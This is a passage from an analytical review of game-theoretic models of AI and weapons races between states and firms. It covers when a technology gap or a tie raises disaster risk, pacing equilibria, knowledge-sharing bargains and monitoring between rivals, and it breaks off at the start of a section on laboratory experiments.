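In all the calculations so far, the loser's technology is harmless, but a state can have an accident while testing a technology even if its rival wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by replacing the winner's safety with a weighted average of both states' safety. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from 1, where only the winner's safety counts, to 0.5, where both states' safety counts equally. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, the disaster risk rises steadily as the loser's weight increases, whatever the states know about each other.

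One reason is that the loser is more likely to be the weaker state, which tends to cut more corners. In the earlier example with a decisiveness of 10 and a lead of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.91 and the laggard 0.57. If both levels count equally, they average 0.74, and the disaster risk rises from 15 to 26 percent even though neither state has changed its behavior. In a tie, both states choose the same safety level, so averaging changes nothing. Giving the loser more weight therefore removes part of the advantage that a gap has over a tie.

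The other reason is free-riding, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a public-good effect. Each state now benefits from its rival's precautions without paying for them. Its own precautions partly protect a future in which the rival has won, which it values at only 1 minus its enmity. Each state therefore spends less on safety, just as countries cut pollution less when they share the benefits but pay for their own cuts.

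The version in which neither state knows any capability isolates free-riding, because both states choose the same safety and selection has no effect. The formula then multiplies each state's safety by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − enmity). Moving from a γ of 1 to equal weights cuts safety by 25 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and by 45 percent at an enmity of 0.9, unless the states were already taking more than enough care. Free-riding therefore makes both ties and gaps more dangerous.

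In the weighted average, the loser's contribution to the risk is still a fixed share. The loser never decides whether its technology is good enough to use, whereas the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model does.

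## A model in which a capable laggard is more dangerous than a tie

A laggard that can deploy the technology it already has may cause the disaster itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford and colleagues, presents a model in which this possibility can make a gap several times as dangerous as a tie. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the paper. No later version seems to exist, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited the 2022 draft in September 2026.

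### How the race works

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. Neither state can speed this up.

In every period, each state either waits or deploys. A state at level 2 can deploy at full capability or at reduced capability, using a level 1 version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only the level 1 version, so it always deploys at the limit of what it knows.

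The choice between versions can be about how a state uses a weapon as well as how it builds one. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with him. This made the weapons more useful in a war, but Eisenhower knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

A deployment can cause a disaster, fail harmlessly or win the race. The chance of disaster is δ₀ at full capability and a smaller δ₁ at one level below. The chance of harmless failure is σ₁ for a level 1 version and a smaller σ₂ for a level 2 version. If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss settles the order if the versions are equally capable. The second version is deployed only if the first fails harmlessly. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered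 the technology and can win without risk.

As in the earlier bell-curve example, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1, where e is enmity. Here e is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In the gap, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In the tie, both are at level 2.

### A worked example

Suppose that α is close to 0, so the race almost always ends before either state learns anything more. Let δ₀ be 0.11, δ₁ 0.01, σ₁ 0.87, σ₂ 0.75 and e 0.9. This example is an illustration that does not appear in the paper, although δ₀, δ₁ and σ₂ have the values that Stafford and colleagues use to chart their main result. Each attempt then has these chances:

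| Attempt | Disaster | Harmless failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at level 1, full capability | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| State at level 2, reduced capability | 1% | 87% | 12% |
| State at level 2, full capability | 11% | 75% | 14% |

The laggard does better if it makes some of the attempts itself, even though its technology is more than five times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If the laggard waits, the leader will keep trying at reduced capability until it wins or causes a disaster. The laggard's expected loss from each of the leader's attempts is 0.118, of which 0.01 comes from disaster and 0.12 × 0.9 from defeat. Its expected loss from each of its own attempts is only 0.11, and both kinds of attempt are equally likely to end the race.

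The two losses are equal when 0.01 + 0.12e = 0.11, so the enmity e is about 0.83. In general, the laggard deploys against such a leader if e is above (δ₀ − δ₁)/(1 − σ₁ − δ₁).

When both deploy, half of the attempts that end the race are the laggard's, and the disaster risk is (δ₀ + δ₁)/(2(1 − σ₁)), or about 46 percent. The leader wins another 46 percent of the time and the laggard 8 percent. If the laggard had waited, the disaster risk would have been 8 percent and the leader would have won the other 92 percent of the time. The laggard's gamble therefore turns many more of the leader's victories into disasters than into victories for the laggard. It raises the laggard's expected payoff by only 0.03 and lowers the leader's by 0.45.

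If the laggard catches up, both states deploy at reduced capability. The disaster risk is then δ₁/(1 − σ₁), or about 8 percent, one-sixth of the risk when one state is behind. If α is 1 percent per period, as in the paper's chart, the risk is about 44 percent when one state is behind and 7 percent when they are tied.

### Why catching up brings caution

The former laggard is as hostile as before, but it now understands the technology better. It can get the same performance with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent, so its chance of winning with each attempt rises from 2 to 12 percent.

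It can now also deploy at full capability, which would raise its chance of victory from 12 to 14 percent but bring the chance of disaster back up to 11 percent. If its rival is deploying at reduced capability, the added risk outweighs the gain even at an enmity of 0.9, so it holds back.

This is almost the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a laggard becomes less careful as it approaches the leader. In that model, skipping precautions always makes a team faster, whatever it knows. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state learns to make a given level of performance safer over time. They cite the researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expected military AI to be riskiest just after it makes something new possible. The argument for caution after catching up is therefore strongest for technologies that become safer as their owners understand them better. It would not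 apply to a laggard that stole or copied a rival's system without learning how to control it.

### When the gap is riskier and when the tie is

Stafford and colleagues' second proposition gives general conditions. It depends on the product e(1 − σ₁), where 1 − σ₁ is the effectiveness of the lagging technology. Strictly, this is the chance that a level 1 attempt ends the race, whether by victory or disaster, but since they hold the disaster probabilities fixed, a higher value means a better chance of winning. There are three regions, separated by 2δ₁ and a higher threshold, τ:

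| e(1 − σ₁) | In the gap | In the tie | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below 2δ₁ | Both wait until one masters the technology | Both wait until one masters the technology | Neither, because there is no risk |
| Above 2δ₁, up to τ | The laggard waits, and the leader waits or deploys at reduced capability | Both deploy at reduced capability | The tie |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys, and the leader deploys at reduced or full capability | Both deploy at reduced capability | The gap |

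The first threshold comes from the choice that level states face. If both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects to lose e/2. One attempt at reduced capability has a 1 − σ₁ chance of ending the race and avoiding that loss, but also a δ₁ chance of disaster. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − σ₁)e/2 > δ₁, or equivalently, if e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁.

The laggard starts to gamble at the second threshold, τ. According to the proposition, τ lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, or between 0.02 and 0.15 in the worked example. When progress is negligible, τ is about 0.11. In the example, e(1 − σ₁) is 0.117, so the example is only just inside the dangerous region.

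Greater effectiveness can partly make up for lower enmity, and vice versa. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, a laggard whose attempts end the race 12 percent of the time gambles only if its enmity is above 0.91. At 14 percent, the threshold falls to 0.77. But the model's assumptions keep this rate, 1 − σ₁, between 11 and 15 percent in this example, so a laggard with enmity below about 0.71 never gambles.

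The proposition also requires δ₁ to be low, δ₀ to be neither too low nor too high, and α to be either very low or very high. If δ₀ is too high, even a hostile laggard finds its technology too dangerous to use. If δ₀ is too low, tied competitors have no reason to deploy at less than full capability. These conditions guarantee the result, but Stafford and colleagues also find a similar pattern in calculations across many other settings. Even in a special case where every state deploys at full capability throughout, a tie is safer when enmity and effectiveness are high, because someone is more likely to win or master the technology before a disaster.

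The difference in risk between a tie and a gap can be much larger in one region than in the other. With an enmity of 0.5 and an α of 1 percent, the worked example falls in the region where the tie is riskier, but the disaster risk rounds to 7.2 percent with either a tie or a gap. With a gap, the laggard waits and the leader deploys alone, at the same reduced capability that both would choose in a tie. For a slow-moving technology like this one, moving from a gap to a tie would barely raise the risk at moderate enmity and would prevent most of it at very high enmity. A tie can be much riskier than a gap when progress is fast, because a leader may then master the technology before its rival catches up.

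### Why the leader may take more risk

A leader facing a reckless laggard cannot make the race safe by waiting. In the worked example, if the leader waits, the laggard keeps deploying alone and the risk of disaster is about 85 percent. If the leader deploys at reduced capability, its own attempts add some danger, but the total risk falls to 46 percent because the leader often wins before the laggard causes a disaster.

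Full capability would give the leader the first attempt in every period, but in this example it would also raise the disaster risk to about 55 percent, so the leader does not use it. If the technology were slightly better, and full capability failed harmlessly 71 percent of the time instead of 75, the leader would use it and the disaster risk would be 49 percent. The leader would accept about 3 percentage points more risk than at reduced capability because the laggard's chance of winning would fall from about 8 percent to 4. Even with this better technology, two level states would both choose reduced capability, and the risk would stay at 8 percent.

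Stafford and colleagues compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state fights now because it fears what a rival will do later.

The advantage of a tie shrinks if the leading technology is effective enough that level states also use it at full capability. In the example, they would do so if the full version failed harmlessly only 60 percent of the time. The disaster risk would then be about 37 percent in the gap and 28 percent in the tie, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 6. A laggard that catches up to a very effective but poorly understood technology may want to use that one at full capability too.

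### How safer technology can make the race more dangerous

When a technology becomes safer, people may use it more aggressively and lose some of the safety benefit. This is called risk compensation. In a race, risk compensation can more than cancel the benefit, because a competitor that starts using a more powerful version puts pressure on its rival to do the same.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an enmity of 0.3, an α of 25 percent, a δ₁ of 5 percent, a σ₁ of 0.5 and a σ₂ of 0.05. They vary only δ₀, the chance that a deployment at full capability causes a disaster. Solving the model at their settings gives these disaster risks:

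| δ₀ | What the states do | Risk starting from a gap | Risk starting from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | In a gap, both wait. In a tie, both deploy at reduced capability. | 4% | 9% |
| 19% | In a gap, only the leader deploys, at reduced capability. In a tie, both deploy at full capability. | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | Both deploy at full capability in a gap or a tie. | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy at full capability in a gap or a tie. | 6% | 6% |

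Suppose researchers reduce δ₀ from 22 to 16 percent. Every deployment at full capability becomes safer, but a race that starts with a gap becomes more than four times as risky, because both states begin to use versions they had avoided. Further reductions in δ₀ lower the risk, since the states are already using their most powerful versions and have nothing more dangerous to switch to. But even at a δ₀ of 6 percent, the race is riskier than it was at 22 percent.

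At 22 percent, the leader waits while it is ahead because a tie would be fairly safe. At 19 percent, both states would deploy fully in a tie, so the leader deploys at reduced capability to try to win before the laggard catches up. The chance that the leader's own deployment causes a disaster is 5 percent in both cases, so its behavior changes because of what it expects in a tie.

Higher enmity makes competitors willing to use their most powerful versions sooner, so they have less caution that a safety improvement could undo. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when rivals are bitter and would take the risk anyway than when they are moderately hostile. Reducing enmity never increases the disaster risk in the model's safest equilibrium.

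These reversals are as large as they are partly because the model offers few options. A state at level 2 can choose only between two versions, so a slight improvement in safety can make it switch. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, in which competitors choose along a continuous trade-off between safety and performance. There too, competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. But a net increase in risk requires two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety even makes restraint easier, partly because competitors then give up less by keeping to the safe pace.

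Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share small safety improvements to a powerful weapon until they can reduce its risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful alternative safe enough to replace it. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. In 2022, they wrote that major militaries had held back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while large risks remained.

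### Changes to the model that leave the result standing

In one extension of the model, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. For example, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War. In this version, a leader has no reason to deploy early to protect itself from a laggard's mistake. But a laggard can still gain by cutting corners, and both main results hold. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players also bore only their own risks, is therefore more relevant than it first appears.

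The original model also gives competitors a strong reason to be patient, since level 3 is perfectly safe. In another extension, Stafford and colleagues remove that incentive, so that using the most advanced technology at full capability is as dangerous at level 3 as at the lower levels. The results are similar. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and effectiveness are both high, and safest when either is low.

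With three competitors, a race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or effectiveness is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Bringing one of two laggards up to the leader's level may therefore reduce the risk, even if bringing up the second would increase it again.

### Where the model is weaker

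The same race can have more than one equilibrium, and Stafford and colleagues compare only the safest equilibrium in the gap with the safest in the tie. In their worked example, if two tied states each expect the other to deploy at reduced capability, both do so, and the disaster risk is 8 percent. If each expects the other to deploy at full capability, both do so, and the risk is 44 percent. The gap has only one equilibrium, with a risk of 46 percent. Almost all the benefit of catching up therefore depends on the two states expecting restraint from each other, which may be hard for states with an enmity of 0.9.

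Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may fail to coordinate on the safest equilibrium. In their calculations, the difference between the safest and the most dangerous equilibrium is largest when the incentive to trade safety for performance is moderate, because competitors then hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same.

The model also fixes the rate of progress and assumes that knowledge about safety arrives along with knowledge about performance. In a real race, a tied company that fears falling behind may move researchers from safety work to making its systems more powerful. The model covers only premature or overly ambitious deployment and leaves out this corner-cutting, which is the main danger of a close race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A tie might therefore make each side deploy more carefully but with less knowledge about safety than it would have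 had in a slower race. The model can't show which effect would be larger.

The model also leaves out the resources that effort uses. If staying in the race took up too many of them, a state might deploy a dangerous version just to end it. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because states can usually build strength in other ways and can't easily shift most of their resources to research.

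In this model, the laggard's chance of success with a given attempt does not depend on how far ahead the leader is, although the leader may win first. This assumption suits a weapon that either works or does not better than it suits a commercial race, where customers may ignore a product that works if a much better one is available. The model also has no discouragement effect, which in other models lets a leader win by getting so far ahead that its rival gives up. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a race with this effect, corner-cutting would be worst around the point where the laggard is about to drop out, because a little extra progress would be worth most there.

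Enmity, too, is hard to estimate, because it depends on which disaster a rival's victory is compared with. A lagging government might regard a rival's military dominance as 90 percent as bad as an accidental war with limited casualties, but only 10 percent as bad as human extinction. It might therefore risk such a war but not extinction. If officials expect a small accident when the real danger is extinction, they will behave as if enmity were high and accept a risk they would refuse if they understood it.

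### Helping the laggard or the leader

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries should do if two great powers are highly hostile and the laggard is ready to gamble with its most advanced weapon. In the model, these other countries might make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get further ahead, so that the laggard would stop competing.

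Both policies can succeed in the worked example, but only with precise information. If the effectiveness of the lagging technology fell from 13 to 12 percent, the laggard would no longer gamble at an enmity of 0.9, and the disaster risk would fall from 46 to 8 percent. Helping the laggard all the way to level 2 would also reduce the risk to 8 percent, if both sides then showed restraint.

Giving a laggard partial help could greatly increase the risk. A laggard with an enmity of 0.8 waits if its technology is 13 percent effective, so the risk is 8 percent. If outside help makes the technology 14 percent effective but no safer, the laggard gambles and the risk rises to 43 percent. No government could measure enmity or effectiveness this precisely, although the thresholds would be less abrupt if states were unsure of each other's strength.

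Helping the leader has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't necessarily make the laggard give up. When the leader's full version fails harmlessly 60 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, the laggard in the example still gambles. The leader tends to win sooner, which lowers the risk, but only to 37 percent. The laggard stops gambling when its own technology no longer gives it a good enough chance, so holding back the laggard and speeding up the leader can affect the risk differently even if they widen the gap equally.

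Stafford and colleagues warn against general advice to close or widen gaps, and these difficulties support that warning. The researchers see the model mainly as a way to identify dangerous moments in a race, when governments should also consider trust-building institutions, rewards and penalties.

Greater openness could reduce or increase the danger. If spying ended most technological secrets, hostile rivals would be tied more often and might take fewer risks than a laggard would. But weak laggards would also become capable, and a state with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it quickly. Stafford and colleagues suspect this would be worse with many competitors. Two tied powers may wait because each has a good chance of being the first to make the technology safe, but with five, each has a smaller chance.

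A leader could also attach conditions to its help. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which countries give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, it could end the payments once the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. But when the rewards for winning are high, Stafford and Trager find that the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

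## Whether a gap or a tie makes it easier to slow down together

Competitors who can watch each other may slow down together, because each can speed up again if the other cheats. If one of them is ahead, it first has to decide whether to give up its lead, and it probably won't unless it expects its rival to slow down after catching up.

### When a leader lets its rival catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the chance of disaster per unit of time can grow with that firm's distance above it. The less advanced firm adds no danger, however fast it moves. A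 disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. The leader may slow down or pause until the follower catches up, and the two then advance together at rate g. If the firms are level and already above the threshold, they pause to let safety catch up, unless it is too far behind.

This equilibrium exists only if racing is dangerous enough. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that figure, each firm prefers endless racing to endless pacing. Each can also guarantee itself at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so the firms cannot sustain pacing.

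The other cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. Above this cutoff, a firm at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Because the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing hazard.

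In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which gives these ranges:

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, so two firms that underestimate the danger may race when they would have slowed down had they understood it.

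The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so either equilibrium is possible. The leader is exactly at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it keeps to the safe pace until the rival catches up, and the rival then goes on racing, the leader has to race again and earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit. It earns 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it won't slow down if it expects the rival to keep racing. If the rival instead kept to the safe pace after catching up, the same slowdown would earn the leader about 0.370, according to the model's formulas.

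The follower has reason to hurry, because if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and might not wait at all. Hurrying is harmless here only because the follower's technology can't cause a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can cause one, so the time it spent catching up would be dangerous.

A leader refuses to give up its lead if the gap is too large, because the follower's progress reduces the leader's profits while it waits. With the numbers above, a leader at the threshold will wait for a rival that is up to about 0.29 behind, roughly three times the gap in the example. If the rival is further behind, the leader races forever. The leader may also refuse if its technology is far above the threshold, since it would then have to go a long time without growth while the danger remained.

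This complicates the argument that a long lead gives a leader time for safety. In Amodei's scenario, the leader uses six months of a two-year lead for safety and stays ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can also slow down for a while and then race again, but against a rival that never slows down, this is worthwhile only when the lead is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, a leader slows down only to move towards a tie, and doing so becomes less attractive as its lead grows.

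### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, which is when its rival sees it. A firm that cheats can race throughout the lag while its rival still paces. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and the rival can't close it because both are now at full speed.

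With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula implies that firms can keep pacing only if a cheat can gain a lead of no more than about 0.3 before its rival notices. That lead would make the cheat's profits about 36 percent higher than if the two were level. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue no matter how long cheating goes unnoticed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, track their internal progress. In one-shot models, knowing a rival's position can make a close race more dangerous, but in their model it helps because a firm can respond to what it sees. The benefit is greatest between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms race no matter how well they can see each other's progress.

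### How far level firms go before they stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models how far firms push a technology before they stop for good. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the final level of technology lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at the starting point. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop at the same level. Such a firm always expects its next step to put it ahead, so it overestimates what the step will earn. At the upper bound, even this overestimated gain does not justify the danger. If either firm stops there,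 the other has no reason to continue, and since both know this, neither goes further.

In an example where the more advanced firm gets a larger share of the market, a firm with a stranded rival would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two tied firms go on to about 3.5 in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute. Their settings imply a 44 percent chance of disaster on the way to 1.9 and a 78 percent chance on the way to 3.5. Dominance reduces the risk because a firm that already has most of the market gains little by extending its lead, but the risk stays high because the firm considers only its own profits. In other examples, where a rival's progress does not change the percentage gain from a firm's next step, the two stopping levels are the same and dominance makes no difference.

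A gap can also open during the race. When a small lead wins a large part of the market, one firm may stop early and let the other go ahead. The firm that continues then faces a weaker rival, gains less from each further step, and stops below the upper bound. If both firms stop at the same time, they always stop at the upper bound. Such a gap therefore leads to a less advanced and less dangerous technology than a tie, although each firm might prefer the other to stop early.

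### Monitoring and trust

A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes long enough to notice, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, so if the unit of time is a year, two racing firms would last one year on average before a disaster. Endless racing is an equilibrium in this example only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Safe profits are worth so much more than a short race that stopping can be worthwhile even when the rival is slow to respond.

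Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be an irrational type that never stops, and news takes two years on average to arrive. With the same numbers as before, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, both race until disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop together immediately or never stop. Above 17 percent, a rational firm is willing to stop first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. These percentages depend on the chosen numbers and are a poor guide to how much trust real companies need.

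Better monitoring can make it harder for firms to slow down together when trust is low. A firm that expects news quickly may keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. When each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, reducing the average delay in learning what the rival has done from three years to one removes the possibility of stopping together. If the delay is less than about six months, restraint becomes possible again, because one firm can stop first and a rational rival will soon hear of it and follow.

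All of this assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If firms could restart development, they could threaten to do so, and Fudenberg and Koh expect such threats to support either earlier or later stopping. If the technology stayed dangerous after development ended, firms would care about how quickly the danger was growing, not how high it already was. Firms that already faced a high risk would have less to lose and would race for longer.

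### Sharing findings to remove the contest

Competitors can also close a gap, or prevent one from opening, by sharing what they discover. Gan examines this in a model of three evenly matched AI labs during a "takeoff". This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a disaster caused by any lab destroys the value of all three.

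| Arrangement | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan explains the difference by calculating how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving profits a month later. For a racing lab, it is 8.3 points. It rises by 0.5 points because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and by another 7.5 because a month's delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

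If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same technology and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring forward progress and danger for everyone in the same proportion, so no lab would have a reason to go faster than the common rule allows.

In practice, a lab that publishes late keeps a temporary lead, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement. The model also leaves out that foreign rivals could read the findings. If Stafford and colleagues are right about capable laggards, publication could make a race between countries more dangerous while making the race between domestic labs safer.

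Much of the comparison rests on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how much labs would slow down if competition had already shortened a takeoff to 18 months, but it can't show that competition has this effect. The 69 months also depend on safety knowledge accumulating over time. Without that, even a common rule would not slow the labs.

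When Gan assumes a 25 percent risk in an 18-month race, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the share of the difference explained by the contest falls from 65 to 44 percent. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the labs' disregard for danger to others. If the racing takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed spending, however strong the contest is. The model is better evidence that labs would slow down under a common rule than that they would slow down by any particular number of months.

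Gan compares only tied labs, but the prize formula also applies to unequal ones. A lab six months ahead of two tied rivals gains about 4 percent less from each extra month of lead than it would in a three-way tie. A lab 18 months ahead gains about a third less. On these numbers, a lead of a few months would hardly reduce the pressure on the leader.

### Trading knowledge for a laggard's restraint

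A leader that won't publish all its discoveries may still agree to share some older ones. Stafford and Trager model two states that do research until one reaches transformative AI, which brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take. Either state's research may also cause accidents that hurt both.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race. The bargain does not make the leader slow down, but it reduces accidents because only one state does research and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested.

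In Stafford and Trager's main example, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its knowledge. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

The range also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth before anyone reaches the final breakthrough. If they are worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up without one. If they are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and only a moderate gap may prevent a race. If they are worth more still, no gap prevents one. This last case may be the most relevant to AI companies, which can sell each improvement as they make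 it.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In the main example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, then at any gap the laggard would accept the bargain but the leader would refuse it, because the leader would no longer fear a loss enough to share.

The bargain does not always require good monitoring. A laggard could take the leader's discoveries and do research in secret, but this may not be worthwhile if the breakthrough is far away or an accident would do great harm. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise to share one discovery at fixed intervals. The bargain can hold in both cases under some conditions, although the possibility of secret research rules out some bargains that would otherwise hold.

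Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1958, American intelligence judged that several countries without nuclear weapons could build them within ten years. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft treaty by the end of 1966, but some of these countries objected and demanded access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers added guarantees of that access before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. The laggards were close enough to building weapons that the superpowers had reason to persuade them, and most were far enough behind to accept the offer.

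The example also shows the danger of sharing. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States intended to trade civilian help for restraint, though he accepts that other countries demanded something in return.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Two competitors can watch and threaten each other more easily than many can. Even without such threats, splitting resources among more firms reduces safety in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, the extra resources can go to safety as well as speed. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) quotes Dziuda as favouring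 policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Gan assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power as others join, and still finds that the risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

The researchers disagree more about how much one firm can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of three labs adopts the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals could respond to slight restraint by speeding up. Gan therefore expects little from voluntary pledges,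 or from agreements that don't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026.

### Which results favour a tie and which favour a dominant leader

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes the strongest case for a tie, or for a gap small enough to close. Firms that are level can slow down together when the danger is high enough, while a firm with a large lead may keep racing. Gan's result on shared findings also favours a tie, provided no lab can pull ahead. In both cases the benefit depends on the conditions around the tie, and level firms that distrust each other or can't see each other's progress may still race.

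*Racing to Ruin* supports having a dominant leader in markets where a distant rival gives a firm less reason to push further. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' findings support having few firms, and Gan's formula implies that a single lab would move as slowly as three labs under a common rule. Stafford and Trager's results support a large gap when ordinary discoveries are worth little, and a moderate gap when those discoveries are worth more and the final prize is large.

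In Gan's model, a single lab chooses the same pace as three labs that share everything, because in both cases no lab has a rival to beat. Dominance has the practical advantage of requiring no agreement, but it works only if the laggard is out of the race. A leader that is too far ahead to wait for its rival, but not far enough ahead to ignore it, has the least reason to slow down.

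## Experiments and role-played games

Mathematical models of races usually assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it. Experimenters can check this by paying people to race each other. Most of these experiments measure either how much effort people make or how much risk they take. People who are behind tend to make less effort but take more risk, so how dangerous a laggard looks can depend on which of the two an experiment measures.

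### How hard people compete

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a version of the 1983 patent race model by Fudenberg and colleagues. Each of 94 participants ran ten races against randomly chosen opponents. In every round, both players invested 0, 1 or 2 points, which cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units of experimental money. If both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, and players who reached that target in the same round with equal scores shared the prize.

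Some races started level, and in others one player began 2 or 4 points ahead. In the short races, both players began with at least 8 points. Kassab and Xie assigned these leads and made every participant play both sides of each gap, so the results are unlikely to reflect a difference between the kinds of people who lead and the kinds who trail. Average investment per round depended on a player's position at the time:

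| | Behind | Ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
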